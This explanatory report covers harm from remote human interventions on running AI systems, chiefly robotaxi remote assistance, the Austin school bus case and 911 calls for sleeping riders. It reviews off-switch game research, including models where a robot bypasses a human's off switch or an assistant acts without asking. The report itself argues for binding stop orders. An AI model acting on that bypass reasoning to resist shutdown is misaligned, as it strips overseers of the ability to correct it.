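# Harm Done by Remote Human Interventions on Running AI Systems

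## What remote interventions are and what the overseer can see

In a remote intervention, a person at a distance changes, stops or directs an AI system already in use. On January 12, 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and its software sent a remote agent in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports no crash.

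Companies keep people ready to step in remotely because their software still can't handle some situations. This often helps, but the person stepping in sees only part of the scene, and sometimes the intervention itself injures someone, strands them, or cuts them off from a service they depend on.

An overseer is a person or organization that can change, stop or direct an AI system while it is in use. A single robotaxi can have several overseers, such as the agent who answers its queries, the engineers who send it new software and the manager who can take the whole fleet off the road. The company running a chatbot is also an overseer, since it can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, swap the underlying model or close the service. A corrective intervention is an action an overseer takes on a running system to fix or prevent a fault.

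### The kinds of intervention

| Intervention | What the overseer sends | What changes in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Answering (remote assistance) | A reply, an approval or a suggested path | The software has one more piece of information or advice, and keeps driving |
| Remote driving (teleoperation) | Steering, braking and acceleration commands in real time | The distant person does some or all of the driving |
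| Stopping | An order to halt, to one machine or a whole fleet | The system abandons its task and goes to a stopped state |
| Forced resumption | An order to start again | A stopped system goes back to work, whether or not the reason for stopping has gone away |
| Rollback | An instruction to load an earlier version or state | Old code, settings or models replace the current ones |
| Hotfix | An urgent change, outside the normal release process | One part of a live system behaves differently while the rest keeps running |
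| Kill switch | A single "off" signal | The system, or one part of it, stops working at once |
| Withdrawal | An end to access, with or without notice | The system itself may be unchanged, but its users can no longer reach it |

Remote assistance and remote driving differ in who controls the vehicle's movement. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definitions of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Under these, a remote assistant gives "information or advice" to a driverless vehicle that has met something it cannot manage, while a remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time. Advice can be quite specific about where the vehicle should go. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called 911 and later gave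 the car directions to move to the curb.

Real products do not fit neatly into these rows. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only advise, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Tesla said its staff can nudge a car forward or backward, lock and unlock its doors, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. They can also reboot its systems, which is neither advice nor driving.

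The vocabulary is also unsettled among both researchers and regulators. Shi and colleagues note that some researchers reserve "remote intervention" for orders that start, stop or deactivate a vehicle, which excludes both advice and driving. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) limits "intervention" to a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation takes over again, which excludes emergency shutdowns and lasting reconfigurations. Both definitions are too narrow for studying harm, because bad advice and shutdowns can each strand a passenger. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarizes a complaint that a draft UN regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination. As a result, a company can truthfully deny ever driving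 its cars remotely while its staff stop them, restart them and suggest their paths.

The last four rows of the table come from ordinary software practice. They differ from the vehicle cases mainly in how many machines one mistake can affect, since a wrong answer misdirects one car while a bad hotfix can go to every machine that accepts it.

Stopping a vehicle also requires some idea of where it should end up. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for self-driving vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Companies use it as a fallback when the link to the overseer fails. Motional's cars, for instance, move to or hold a safe position and come to a controlled stop. Despite its name, this condition addresses only crash risk. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues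 (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that a car can meet this standard and still block traffic or get in the way of an emergency crew. California has a separate term, vehicle immobilization, for a driverless car stuck in an active travel lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away.

### Telemetry and its gaps

Remote overseers see a running system only through telemetry, the data it sends back, such as video, logs, error rates and usage counts. Engineers decided in advance, sometimes years in advance, which sensors to fit, which readings to transmit and how often, what to discard to save bandwidth, and what should set off an alarm. They had to guess which failures would matter. Software at the overseer's workstation may also modify the sensor data before displaying it, as Shi and colleagues describe.

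Companies differ in what they let remote staff see and hear. Motional gives its remote agents the exterior cameras and sensors but no picture or sound from the cabin, so the person approving the car's next move cannot see or hear a passenger in distress. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says its staff can see and hear the same things as the car's software. Waymo's agents look when a car sends a request, rather than watching continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The California DMV now requires companies seeking to run driverless cars to describe what data their remote assistants receive, how it helps them understand the situation, and the average and maximum delay.

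A remote overseer can miss a problem that nobody is measuring. A smart thermostat in the hallway may report 70 degrees while the baby's room upstairs is at 58, and the app won't show it. Herrmann gives the example of a self-parking car about to roll onto the watered ground around a tree. The driver can see the problem but needs to know whether the car has no sensor for it or has one and is misreading the data. A remote overseer is worse off, because without the sensor they may see no sign of the problem. Similarly, a chatbot company can count messages and errors without knowing that a user took the wrong dose of a medicine after reading a reply.

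Other information reaches the overseer late. Engineers call this delay latency, and it occurs in both directions, from the event to the overseer's screen and from the overseer's command to its effect. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the companies' replies, puts Motional's delay at 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 milliseconds back. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 feet in 300 milliseconds.

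Network delay is probably the smaller part of the problem, though. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad, but the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter, because a person has to look, think and reply. Cars waiting for help are often stopped or moving slowly, but everyone around them keeps moving, so an answer that was right for the image the person saw can be wrong by the time it reaches the car. The lag can be much longer in online services, where an error rate averaged over an hour barely changes in the first minute of a fault and complaints may take days to arrive.

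Other affected people do not appear in the data at all. When a delivery robot parks across a driveway, the operator's records contain the customer, the parcel and the robot, but not the neighbor who cannot get her car out. Tandon and colleagues describe a much worse case from 2026, in which a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene. They attribute the stop to the car's own fallback behavior, but an overseer ordering the same stop would also have been unable to see everyone it affected. The emergency vehicle was within range of the car's cameras, but the wounded people waiting for it were not.

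Better cameras would not have fixed that, because an overseer has no particular reason to wonder about people whom no field in the database represents. Engineers can add a sensor to the baby's room once someone notices the cold, and they can speed up a slow link, but finding these people takes methods such as field studies and incident monitoring, which can pick up what a system's own data leaves out. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, and its report on them includes repeated calls for guidance on both methods.

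### When an intervention counts as the cause

Saying that an intervention caused harm means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened if the overseer had done nothing or had acted differently.

Suppose a company runs an AI system that controls the heating in a thousand apartments, and a fault begins to overheat some of them. An engineer switches the whole system off. That night an elderly tenant, whose heating had been working, falls ill from the cold. If the engineer had done nothing, this tenant would have been fine and the people in the overheated apartments would have suffered. If the engineer had switched off the heating only in the faulty apartments, everyone would have been better off. So the shutdown harmed the tenant compared with either alternative, even if it was better than inaction for the building as a whole. Comparisons with other actions should include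 only those the overseer had the controls to take and could have known to take, since with hindsight there is nearly always a better option.

The choice of comparison matters even in Austin, which looks like a clear case. A correct reply would presumably have kept the car where it was, but with no reply the car might have gone anyway. Waymo says its software settles the vast majority of its own questions before an agent answers, and The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) cites Texas officials' count of at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and a recall in December 2025.

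An overseer can't see what would have happened without an intervention, which skews the record. If a remote agent stops a car that was about to hit a cyclist, the log shows only a stop and a late passenger. If the stop causes a motorcyclist to run into the back of the car, there is a police report, an insurance claim and possibly a federal inquiry. Incident counts therefore include the harms that interventions cause but omit the ones they prevent, which makes intervening look worse than it is. Other biases make it look better. The counts may miss harm to people outside the telemetry, and an overseer can assume that any uneventful intervention prevented a disaster.

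Outsiders also can't calculate the rate at which interventions cause harm, because all seven companies declined to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene, his office reports. Motional wrote that it had never had a crash or near-miss that remote assistance caused or contributed to. That may well be true, but the company reached that conclusion itself, from its own data, and without the number of interventions it is hard to know how good that record is.

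Simulation can partly get around this by replaying the recorded event with a different human decision to see what follows. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, already builds simulations of sessions that its remote staff could have handled better, although it uses them for training. A replay has the same gaps as the recording, so if the sensors never picked up the motorcyclist, the motorcyclist won't appear in the simulation.

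### Harm from other causes

Harm that would have occurred whatever the overseer sent counts as harm by the AI system. The 19 passes in Austin led Waymo to recall its software, and in December 2025 it notified regulators of an update covering 3,067 vehicles. On November 9, 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review came after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). An update that leaves the old fault in place is a harmful intervention only if it makes matters worse, for example if the updated cars pass more buses than they would have without it.

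Failing to intervene is a separate case. Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, recounts in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating its cars during school bus hours and the company refused. The district was not an overseer, because it had no means of stopping a car. Waymo did, and left the cars running. Inaction can be judged by the same comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and it may be just as harmful, but the injury comes from a fault the overseer left alone rather than from a command.

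An attacker who steals an overseer's access can send the same commands and cause the same injuries. Preventing this requires better security, rather than the better information that a mistaken overseer needs. But an intruder might use any control that an overseer has. Aurora makes roughly this argument for giving its staff so few controls. Its trucks accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor a hacker can drive one from afar.

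## When intervening on partial information does more harm than good

An overseer with incomplete telemetry usually has to decide whether to intervene before knowing if anything is wrong. The harm depends on that decision and on whether the system has a fault.

| | The fault is real | There is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | L | 0 |
| Intervene | (1 − r)L + D | C |

L is the loss from a real fault that nobody corrects, and r is the share of that loss an intervention prevents. D is the side damage an intervention does when the fault is real, such as leaving a passenger on a dark road after a necessary stop. C is the harm done by intervening when nothing was wrong.

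Let p be the probability, given the telemetry, that the fault is real. Leaving the system alone then costs pL on average, and intervening costs p[(1 − r)L + D] + (1 − p)C. Intervening is cheaper when

p(rL − D) > (1 − p)C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + rL − D).

This threshold applies only if rL exceeds D. Otherwise the intervention does at least as much damage as it prevents, even when the overseer is certain of the fault. For example, if a car's camera fails while the car is crossing a railroad track, an overseer who is sure of the failure still should not stop the car on the track.

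The threshold can be very low. If the net benefit, rL − D, is 99 times C, intervening is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 1%, and an overseer who does so may be wrong 98 times out of 100 without having made a bad decision. But an overseer who is right 60% of the time does net harm if a needless intervention does more than one and a half times as much harm as the net benefit of a justified one. The share of interventions that turn out to be needless is therefore little guide to an overseer's judgment unless the sizes of these harms and benefits are also known.

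### Sleeping riders

When a robotaxi rider falls asleep, a remote agent can only talk through the speakers and look through the cabin camera, whereas a taxi driver could shake the rider awake. If the rider doesn't respond, company protocols often require a 911 call, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local emergency medical service, says only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to the hospital.

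The problem is a few years old. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes a letter in which San Francisco officials complained that Cruise, another robotaxi company, had made three such calls in a couple of months. Responders found only sleeping passengers.

Suppose for now that the riders who go to the hospital are the ones who needed help, so p = 0.03. Under the rule, a call is justified if the net benefit in a real emergency is more than 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times the cost of a needless call. That threshold is easy to meet if lives are at stake. Suppose a needless call costs $2,000 in crew time and delays to other patients, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, a round figure a little below those US agencies use. Calling for everyone is then better than calling for no one if it saves the lives of more than one in 155 of the riders taken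 to the hospital.

Part of C comes from how the city responds. Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the remote agent can't tell whether the rider is breathing, and Patterson told a city council meeting in April 2026 that these calls are "very resource-heavy". Sending one police officer to knock on the window would lower C because it would take far fewer resources, but it would also lower r because it would do much less for a rider whose heart had stopped.

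Mistakes also affect the company and the city differently. A needless call takes one of Waymo's cars out of service for a while, and the city pays for the crew. A missed emergency could bring the company a lawsuit and a great deal of bad publicity. So a company acting in its own interest would call even when the probability of an emergency was well below 3%, whether or not that suited the city. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Transport Topics, argues that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the industry in this way.

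Timing also matters. A remote agent repeatedly tried to rouse one Waymo rider, Ditto Kasendar, before calling 911, and Los Angeles firefighters woke him nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. Waiting provides information and raises p, because most sleepers eventually wake up and those who don't are more likely to be ill. But it also lowers r, because a stopped heart needs treatment within minutes. An hour is far too long to wait in the kind of emergency that Austin's dispatchers have in mind.

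### What a breathing sensor would change

Dispatchers assume the worst because the agent can't measure a rider's breathing. Suppose, for illustration, that companies fitted a breathing sensor with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it flags 95% of the riders who need a hospital and 10% of those who don't. Of 100 unresponsive riders, three need a hospital. On average, the sensor would flag 2.85 of those three and 9.7 of the other 97, so dispatchers would make about 13 calls instead of 100. A flagged rider would have a 23% chance of needing a hospital, so calling for that rider would do more good than harm on average as long as the benefit of a needed call was more than about 3.4 times the harm of a needless one.

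The downside is 0.15 missed emergencies per 100 riders, or one in 667. At Austin's rate of calls, that is one missed emergency every five years. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. At that rate, one emergency would be missed there every two or three years.

For every 100 riders, the sensor avoids 87.3 needless calls but misses 0.15 emergencies, so it is worth using only if a missed emergency is less than 582 times as bad as a needless call.

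| Net benefit of a call in a real emergency, as a multiple of the cost of a needless call | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Under 3.4 | Never call |
| 3.4 to 582 | Call only if the sensor flags the rider |
| Over 582 | Call for every unresponsive rider |

At the dollar figures above, 582 needless calls cost about $1.16 million. If calling 911 saves the lives of more than about 12% of the riders who go to the hospital, the company should ignore this sensor and accept the needless calls for sleeping riders. If most of the riders who go to the hospital are drunk and would have recovered anyway, using the sensor is better by a wide margin. The second case seems more likely, but nobody has published the diagnoses.

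Engineers could also make the sensor more cautious. At 99.5% sensitivity and 60% specificity, it would produce about 42 calls per 100 riders and miss one emergency per roughly 6,700 riders. This would cut calls by less, but raise the break-even point from 582 to nearly 3,900.

Better telemetry is worth paying for only if some possible reading would change what the overseer does. An overseer who would call 911 whatever the sensor showed gains nothing from a better sensor, at least for that decision.

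All of this uses hospital transport as a rough measure of need. A crew may take a drunk rider to the hospital because there is nowhere else safe to leave him, while someone who has had a seizure may recover and refuse to go. People having a stroke or a diabetic emergency usually keep breathing, so a sensor that detected only breathing would probably fall well short of 95% sensitivity. The 3% is also an average, and an agent who can see that the rider got in outside a bar at 2 a.m. should start from a different number than one watching a rider who collapsed at noon.

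### The off-switch game

An AI system may have information that its overseer lacks, and engineers could build it to act on that information, even if that means continuing after an order to stop. A small literature in game theory examines whether a system should ever disobey such an order.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed a simple case. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do as well as possible for the human. It moves first and has three options, with these payoffs to both of them:

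| Robot's choice | Human presses the off switch | Human doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human's decision | 0 | U |
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a robot assigns an 80% chance to its action being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 8 if she never makes a mistake, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or harm.

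Now suppose that she presses the wrong button with probability e. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. Once e exceeds one third, this falls below 4, and the robot serves her better by bypassing the switch. The break-even error rate falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good, reaching about 9.5% when it is 95% sure. These calculations follow *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), whose approach works for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

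The original paper has a more realistic model of error, in which the human is more likely to slip when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × (how steeply her chance of approving rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrides its best guess).

The first term is the value of her judgment, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss her overrides would cause if she made them at random. For someone who presses the switch at random, the first term is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

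The game assumes that the robot and the human want the same thing, that asking the human has no downside, and that the human knows what the action is worth. Remote overseers rarely meet the last condition. The agent in Michigan who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was presumably trying to answer correctly, but was mistaken about what was happening on the street.

### When each side sees different things

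In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that condition. In their version, the human is still perfectly rational, but the human and the AI each see only part of the situation.

In one of their examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

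| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0 she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she agrees. Refusing on 1.0 is the right choice given what she knows, but half of those refusals block code that would have worked. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

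If they can't share information, the user and the assistant do best when the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from any request that the code is modern, so she always decides correctly whether to allow it. The average payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a rational human can be better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't give her the chance to stop it.

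| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant decides everything alone | 0.5 |
| The assistant always asks | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| The assistant tells the user the code type and she decides | 2 |

The last row matters most for remote oversight. If the assistant reported the type of code, the user could make every decision herself and do better than under any other arrangement. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the AI can communicate everything it observes, no policy does better than always deferring to the human. The example therefore supports improving telemetry more strongly than it supports letting AI systems disobey.

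Smaller improvements in information have odder effects. In a variant with three operating system versions, letting the user see the full version number instead of its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the assistant then asks less often. If the user ignores what a request implies about the code, giving her more information can lower the payoff. An overseer who gets a new data feed might therefore make worse decisions overall if nobody has thought about how the feed fits with what the system does by itself. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

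Partial information can also lead a human to allow a bad action. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall. The floor operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The grasp is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. In the intervention threshold, C is 430 and the net benefit of stopping a bad grasp is 840, so she should step in if she puts the chance of a hazard above 430/(430 + 840), or 34%. At 30%, she lets the robot go ahead. The robot doesn't ask her first, because asking would also reduce the payoff and she would only say yes.

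In Tong's model, this problem disappears if both sides understand a request for help to mean that the robot has found a hazard. The request raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to certainty, so she stops the grasp. A request can substitute for telemetry in this way only if the system reserves requests for real trouble. Remote agents learn much less from a car's request if it sends routine queries all day.

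### The case for obeying anyway

The obvious reply is that a system that second-guesses its overseer is dangerous if its own values or beliefs are wrong, and the off switch exists largely for that situation. Carey (2017) gave a worked example of this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a system learns what a human wants from what she does.

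In Carey's game, a risky action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer made a sign error that causes the system to score the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty system then scores the risky action at 2 or more whatever the human prefers, so it takes that action no matter what she says. This produces the −50 outcome in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no human strategy can bring the average above zero. An off switch that the system can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty system ignores it.

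Carey then makes obedience to the switch a fixed piece of code, separate from the system's reasoning about values. The human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the system does something else. She gets 1 in the 90% of games where it works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The gain disappears if the system can avoid situations where the switch works. But engineers would need to get only one small component right, rather than every belief and value in the system.

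A rough calculation shows how confident we must be in an AI system before letting it refuse stop orders. Suppose that a share e of an overseer's stop orders are needless and each does harm C if the system obeys, while the rest are necessary and each results in harm L if it refuses. Suppose also, generously, that a sound system refuses exactly the needless orders, while a flawed one refuses them all. Allowing refusals then does less expected harm than strict obedience only if the probability that the system is flawed is below eC / ((1 − e)L). If 30% of orders are needless and wrongly refusing a stop does 1,000 times as much harm as obeying a needless one, that probability must be below about 1 in 2,300. Flawed systems also give overseers more reason to send stop orders, so the real requirement would be stricter.

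Nobody can currently certify a complex AI system to that standard, which is a good reason to make stop orders binding when the stakes are high. The reason is weaker when the stakes are low or the overseers are nearly always wrong. Later theoretical work mostly accepts the need for a separate mechanism. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of settings, no single reward function can meet all the standard criteria for accepting correction. It proposes several objectives in strict order of priority, with the safety objectives ahead of the task. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL system will shut down when it should. These include two that a remote operation can't count on: the human never asks for an unneeded shutdown, and the system knows what the human has observed.

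If stop orders are binding, though, an overseer's mistaken order still takes effect, and that can hurt people too. A system can obey while reporting why the order appears to be wrong, which gives the overseer a chance to cancel it.

### How accurate human overrides are

These models leave the human error rate as a free parameter. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best field estimate, drawn from bail hearings. The algorithm was a simple points score, very different from a modern AI system, but the judges could override it much as an overseer can.

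The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Checking those overrides is difficult, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court. The economists relied on the court having assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the true rate for that whole group. The economists extrapolated from these judges to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions. They then compared each judge with the algorithm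 at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who is simply more lenient than the algorithm doesn't count as mistaken. The study therefore tests how well judges estimate p, not how they weigh C against L in setting the intervention threshold.

The judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

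The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar kinds of cases. They differed in how they used information it didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rates for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges' rates barely moved after such cases. A fleet manager could easily react the same way the week after a crash.

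Evidence from other fields is similar but not uniform. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a screening algorithm made worse hires. Abaluck and co-authors found no measurable justification for most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. But Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

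In some ways the bail judges resemble remote overseers reading telemetry quite closely. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and most of them added noise to the information in it. The hearing usually lasted under five minutes, and the defendant attended by video.

But the algorithm was handling routine cases like those it had been tuned on. A robotaxi requests help when its software has already run into difficulty, and a person who recognizes a police officer's hand signal may then have information the software lacks. So the 90% figure is probably too pessimistic for responses to these requests. It seems more relevant to overseers who have a bad feeling about a system that is working normally and intervene without being asked.

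Robotaxi companies could test whether their remote agents do more harm than good. If cars' requests for help go to whichever agent is free, agents get cases almost at random, as the judges did, and the companies already record what each car did next. They could compare each agent's outcomes with other agents' and with simulations of what the software would have done without an answer.

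## Answering a vehicle's question and driving it from afar

A remote agent can give a driverless car a wrong answer that its software acts on, or take the controls and steer the car into something. Both have happened on US streets. In the clearest case of a wrong answer, the agent answered "No" to a car's question about the school bus in Austin.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms stuck out from the driver's side. The street has no median, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The Waymo car, which was empty, was coming the other way. The NTSB gives this sequence:

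1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed, in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

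Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. Four human drivers had passed it illegally before the Waymo car did, while the software obeyed the law until the agent replied. The passing cars may have contributed to the mistake. According to The Star, they prompted the software to query the agent. The agent might also have seen traffic passing the bus and concluded that it wasn't loading.

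That is a guess, because neither the NTSB nor Waymo has published what the agent saw. Other explanations are just as plausible. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, and could have briefly blocked the view. The question also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" to either produces the same reply. The agent may also have been in a hurry, since Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it measures its agents on "correctness and handling time".

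Markey's office wondered whether the agent had a US driver's license. The agent probably did, since the Waymo agents without one work in the Philippines. A license would hardly have mattered, because the agent was asked what the bus's lights were doing, and answering that doesn't require knowing Texas traffic law.

The NTSB's account was still marked preliminary in September 2026. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

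The Austin case is connected to Waymo's December 2025 recall, which followed an investigation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened in October. The car on East Oltorf Street was of the same generation as the recalled vehicles, so it was presumably one of them. The NTSB is also examining a January 14 pass involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added one from March 25.

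The recall may have left some problems unfixed, but the software did stop the car on January 12. Better detection of school buses would have helped in that case only if it had made the question unnecessary or given the software a reason to override the answer.

Crash data would not have revealed the agent's error, because there was no crash. But the bus carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district was already reporting such passes. When an agent wrongly tells a car that a lane is open and no incident follows, the evidence usually stays in the company's logs. The public record contains one confirmed wrong answer of this kind and one possible one, too few to show much about how often agents make this mistake.

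### Whether cars reject bad advice

According to Senator Markey's office, all seven companies assured him that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies' letters do give some reason to believe them. Motional's cars won't carry out a suggested maneuver if they detect an object in the planned path. Nuro, which develops self-driving systems for other companies' vehicles, says its software overrides remote inputs that could create a risk. Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into its path.

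These examples are mostly about paths, which a car can check with its own sensors. If the agent draws a line through a parked van, the software detects the van and refuses the path. According to Waymo's letter, the software "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe".

In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the car's software had requested because it was uncertain, or at least needed confirmation. The software therefore had little to check the reply against. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxis would not act on guidance "that conflicts with reality", even if the remote worker's information was out of date. This assumes that the car perceives its surroundings more accurately than the worker does, which is doubtful in situations where the car needs to ask for help.

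A check for collisions would also have found nothing wrong, because the lane past the bus was presumably clear. The danger is that a child the sensors can't yet detect will step out from in front of the bus, so the law makes everybody wait.

Software could still treat an answer as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose that before asking, the software puts the chance of active signals at 70%, and that agents get such questions right 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

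(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 4.5%.

Suppose also that stopping for an active bus does 1,000 times as much good as a needless wait does harm. By the intervention threshold in the previous section, the car should then stay where it is unless the chance that the bus is active is below about 0.1%. A single "No" can bring the chance that low only if it started below about 5%. If a second agent also answered "No" and the two agents' errors were independent, the chance could start as high as 70%. Their errors wouldn't be independent if both were looking at the same obstructed video.

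So if a car drives off after one "No", either its software already rated the signals as almost certain to be off, or it gave the agent's answer too much weight. The first is possible, since Waymo says its cars sometimes request more context even when they could confidently proceed. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the software's own estimate from that morning.

Waymo says it tests whether its cars refuse unsafe paths with every software release. It also had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance program in 2025. Waymo says the auditors looked at training, daily operations, and whether the work counted as assistance or driving. A more direct test would feed cars false answers in simulation and count how many they act on. None of the seven letters reports results from such a test.

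The assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice is believable for obstacles that their sensors can detect, but the Austin case shows that it is false as a general claim.

### The moped in San Francisco

The possible second case occurred in January 2024, when a Waymo car stopped at an intersection in San Francisco and then started forward while its light was still red. It detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024), a copy of the crash report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, lists no injuries. Waymo reported the incident because a passenger in its car said the moped might have been damaged.

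At least one commentator has blamed a remote agent's mistake for the car's move into the intersection. The crash report doesn't mention an agent. It lists the driver or operator as "None", but that doesn't rule out an agent's involvement, because an agent who only gives advice isn't a driver. The events in the report fit a software error equally well, so the agent's role remains unconfirmed.

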